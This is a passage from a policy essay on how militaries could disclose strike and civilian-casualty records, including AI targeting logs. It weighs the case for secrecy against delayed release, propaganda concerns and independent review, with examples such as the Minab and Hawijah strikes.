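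Members of Congress can also question officials without passing a law. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggests what to ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. But the answers will depend on what records the military keeps. Central Command has already said that it did not know whether AI was involved in a set of strikes in Iraq, which may be true if there was no log.

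### The case for secrecy

Militaries have good reasons to keep some facts about a strike secret. If a military explains how it located a commander, the enemy may identify an informant or stop using a particular phone. Drone video can reveal the camera's resolution and how long a crew watches before firing. Details that look harmless separately can also form a pattern. For example, a list of strike times might show when aircraft are usually overhead.

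Some of these dangers fade with time, and others come from only part of the record. The military could often release a limited version:

| What needs protection | Possible release | What the public would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| An informant or an intercepted call | The time, place, casualties and cause of the mistake | Whether the intelligence was good enough to justify the attack |
| The quality of a drone's camera | Selected or blurred images | Whether the full video shows something different |
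| Forces still in danger | A full list of strikes after 90 days | What happened while the fighting was most intense |
| A pattern across many strikes | Monthly totals for a region | Which strike killed which people |

A 90-day delay would have made the record of the Minab strike public on May 29. By then the first ceasefire had lasted more than seven weeks, so the information would have been much less useful to Iranian forces. The public would still have had it before the Senate's June votes on the war and the November elections. If a campaign ended within days, disclosure after 90 days would be useful only for judging the leaders who had ordered it.

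Totals protect operations well but are hard to check, as the Obama administration's figures showed. The coalition against Islamic State released dates and places during the war. This is good evidence that the military can safely publish more than totals, at least when the enemy has few means of attacking its aircraft. Iran could exploit such details more easily, which is a reason to delay publishing them for longer but not to withhold them permanently.

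The propaganda argument is harder to answer by delaying disclosure. Finkelstein and Kittrie write that enemies exploit civilian deaths to turn opinion against American operations, and that some hide among civilians so that attacks on them will kill more people. If publicity rewards this tactic, an honest casualty report could encourage it. Finkelstein and Kittrie want the Pentagon to record when an enemy's use of human shields contributed to a death, because ordinary casualty statistics do not separate these deaths from others.

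Finkelstein and Kittrie's proposal would add useful information if the Pentagon published its evidence. Without that evidence, readers would have to rely on the military that fired the missile to judge how much of the blame belonged to its enemy. Finkelstein and Kittrie also argue against undercounting civilian harm and want it measured accurately, partly to counter disinformation.

Silence also leaves the enemy free to give its own account. A prompt American account of the Minab strike might have corrected Iran's early death toll, but it would also have confirmed who fired the missile. Nobody has good evidence on whether disclosure or silence does more damage to a military campaign. But an enemy can use a true and embarrassing fact for decades, so a government that accepted the propaganda argument without limits would never have to release such facts. A 2009 executive order forbade officials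 to classify a fact merely to conceal a mistake or prevent embarrassment.

Outsiders cannot tell whether officials have withheld a paragraph to protect an informant or to protect a general's reputation. A reviewer with access to the secret records can check the reason on the public's behalf. The Netherlands appointed an independent commission to investigate the Hawijah bombing, which published its findings in January 2025, almost ten years after the attack. Within weeks, the defense ministry found video of the strike that it had told the commission no longer existed.
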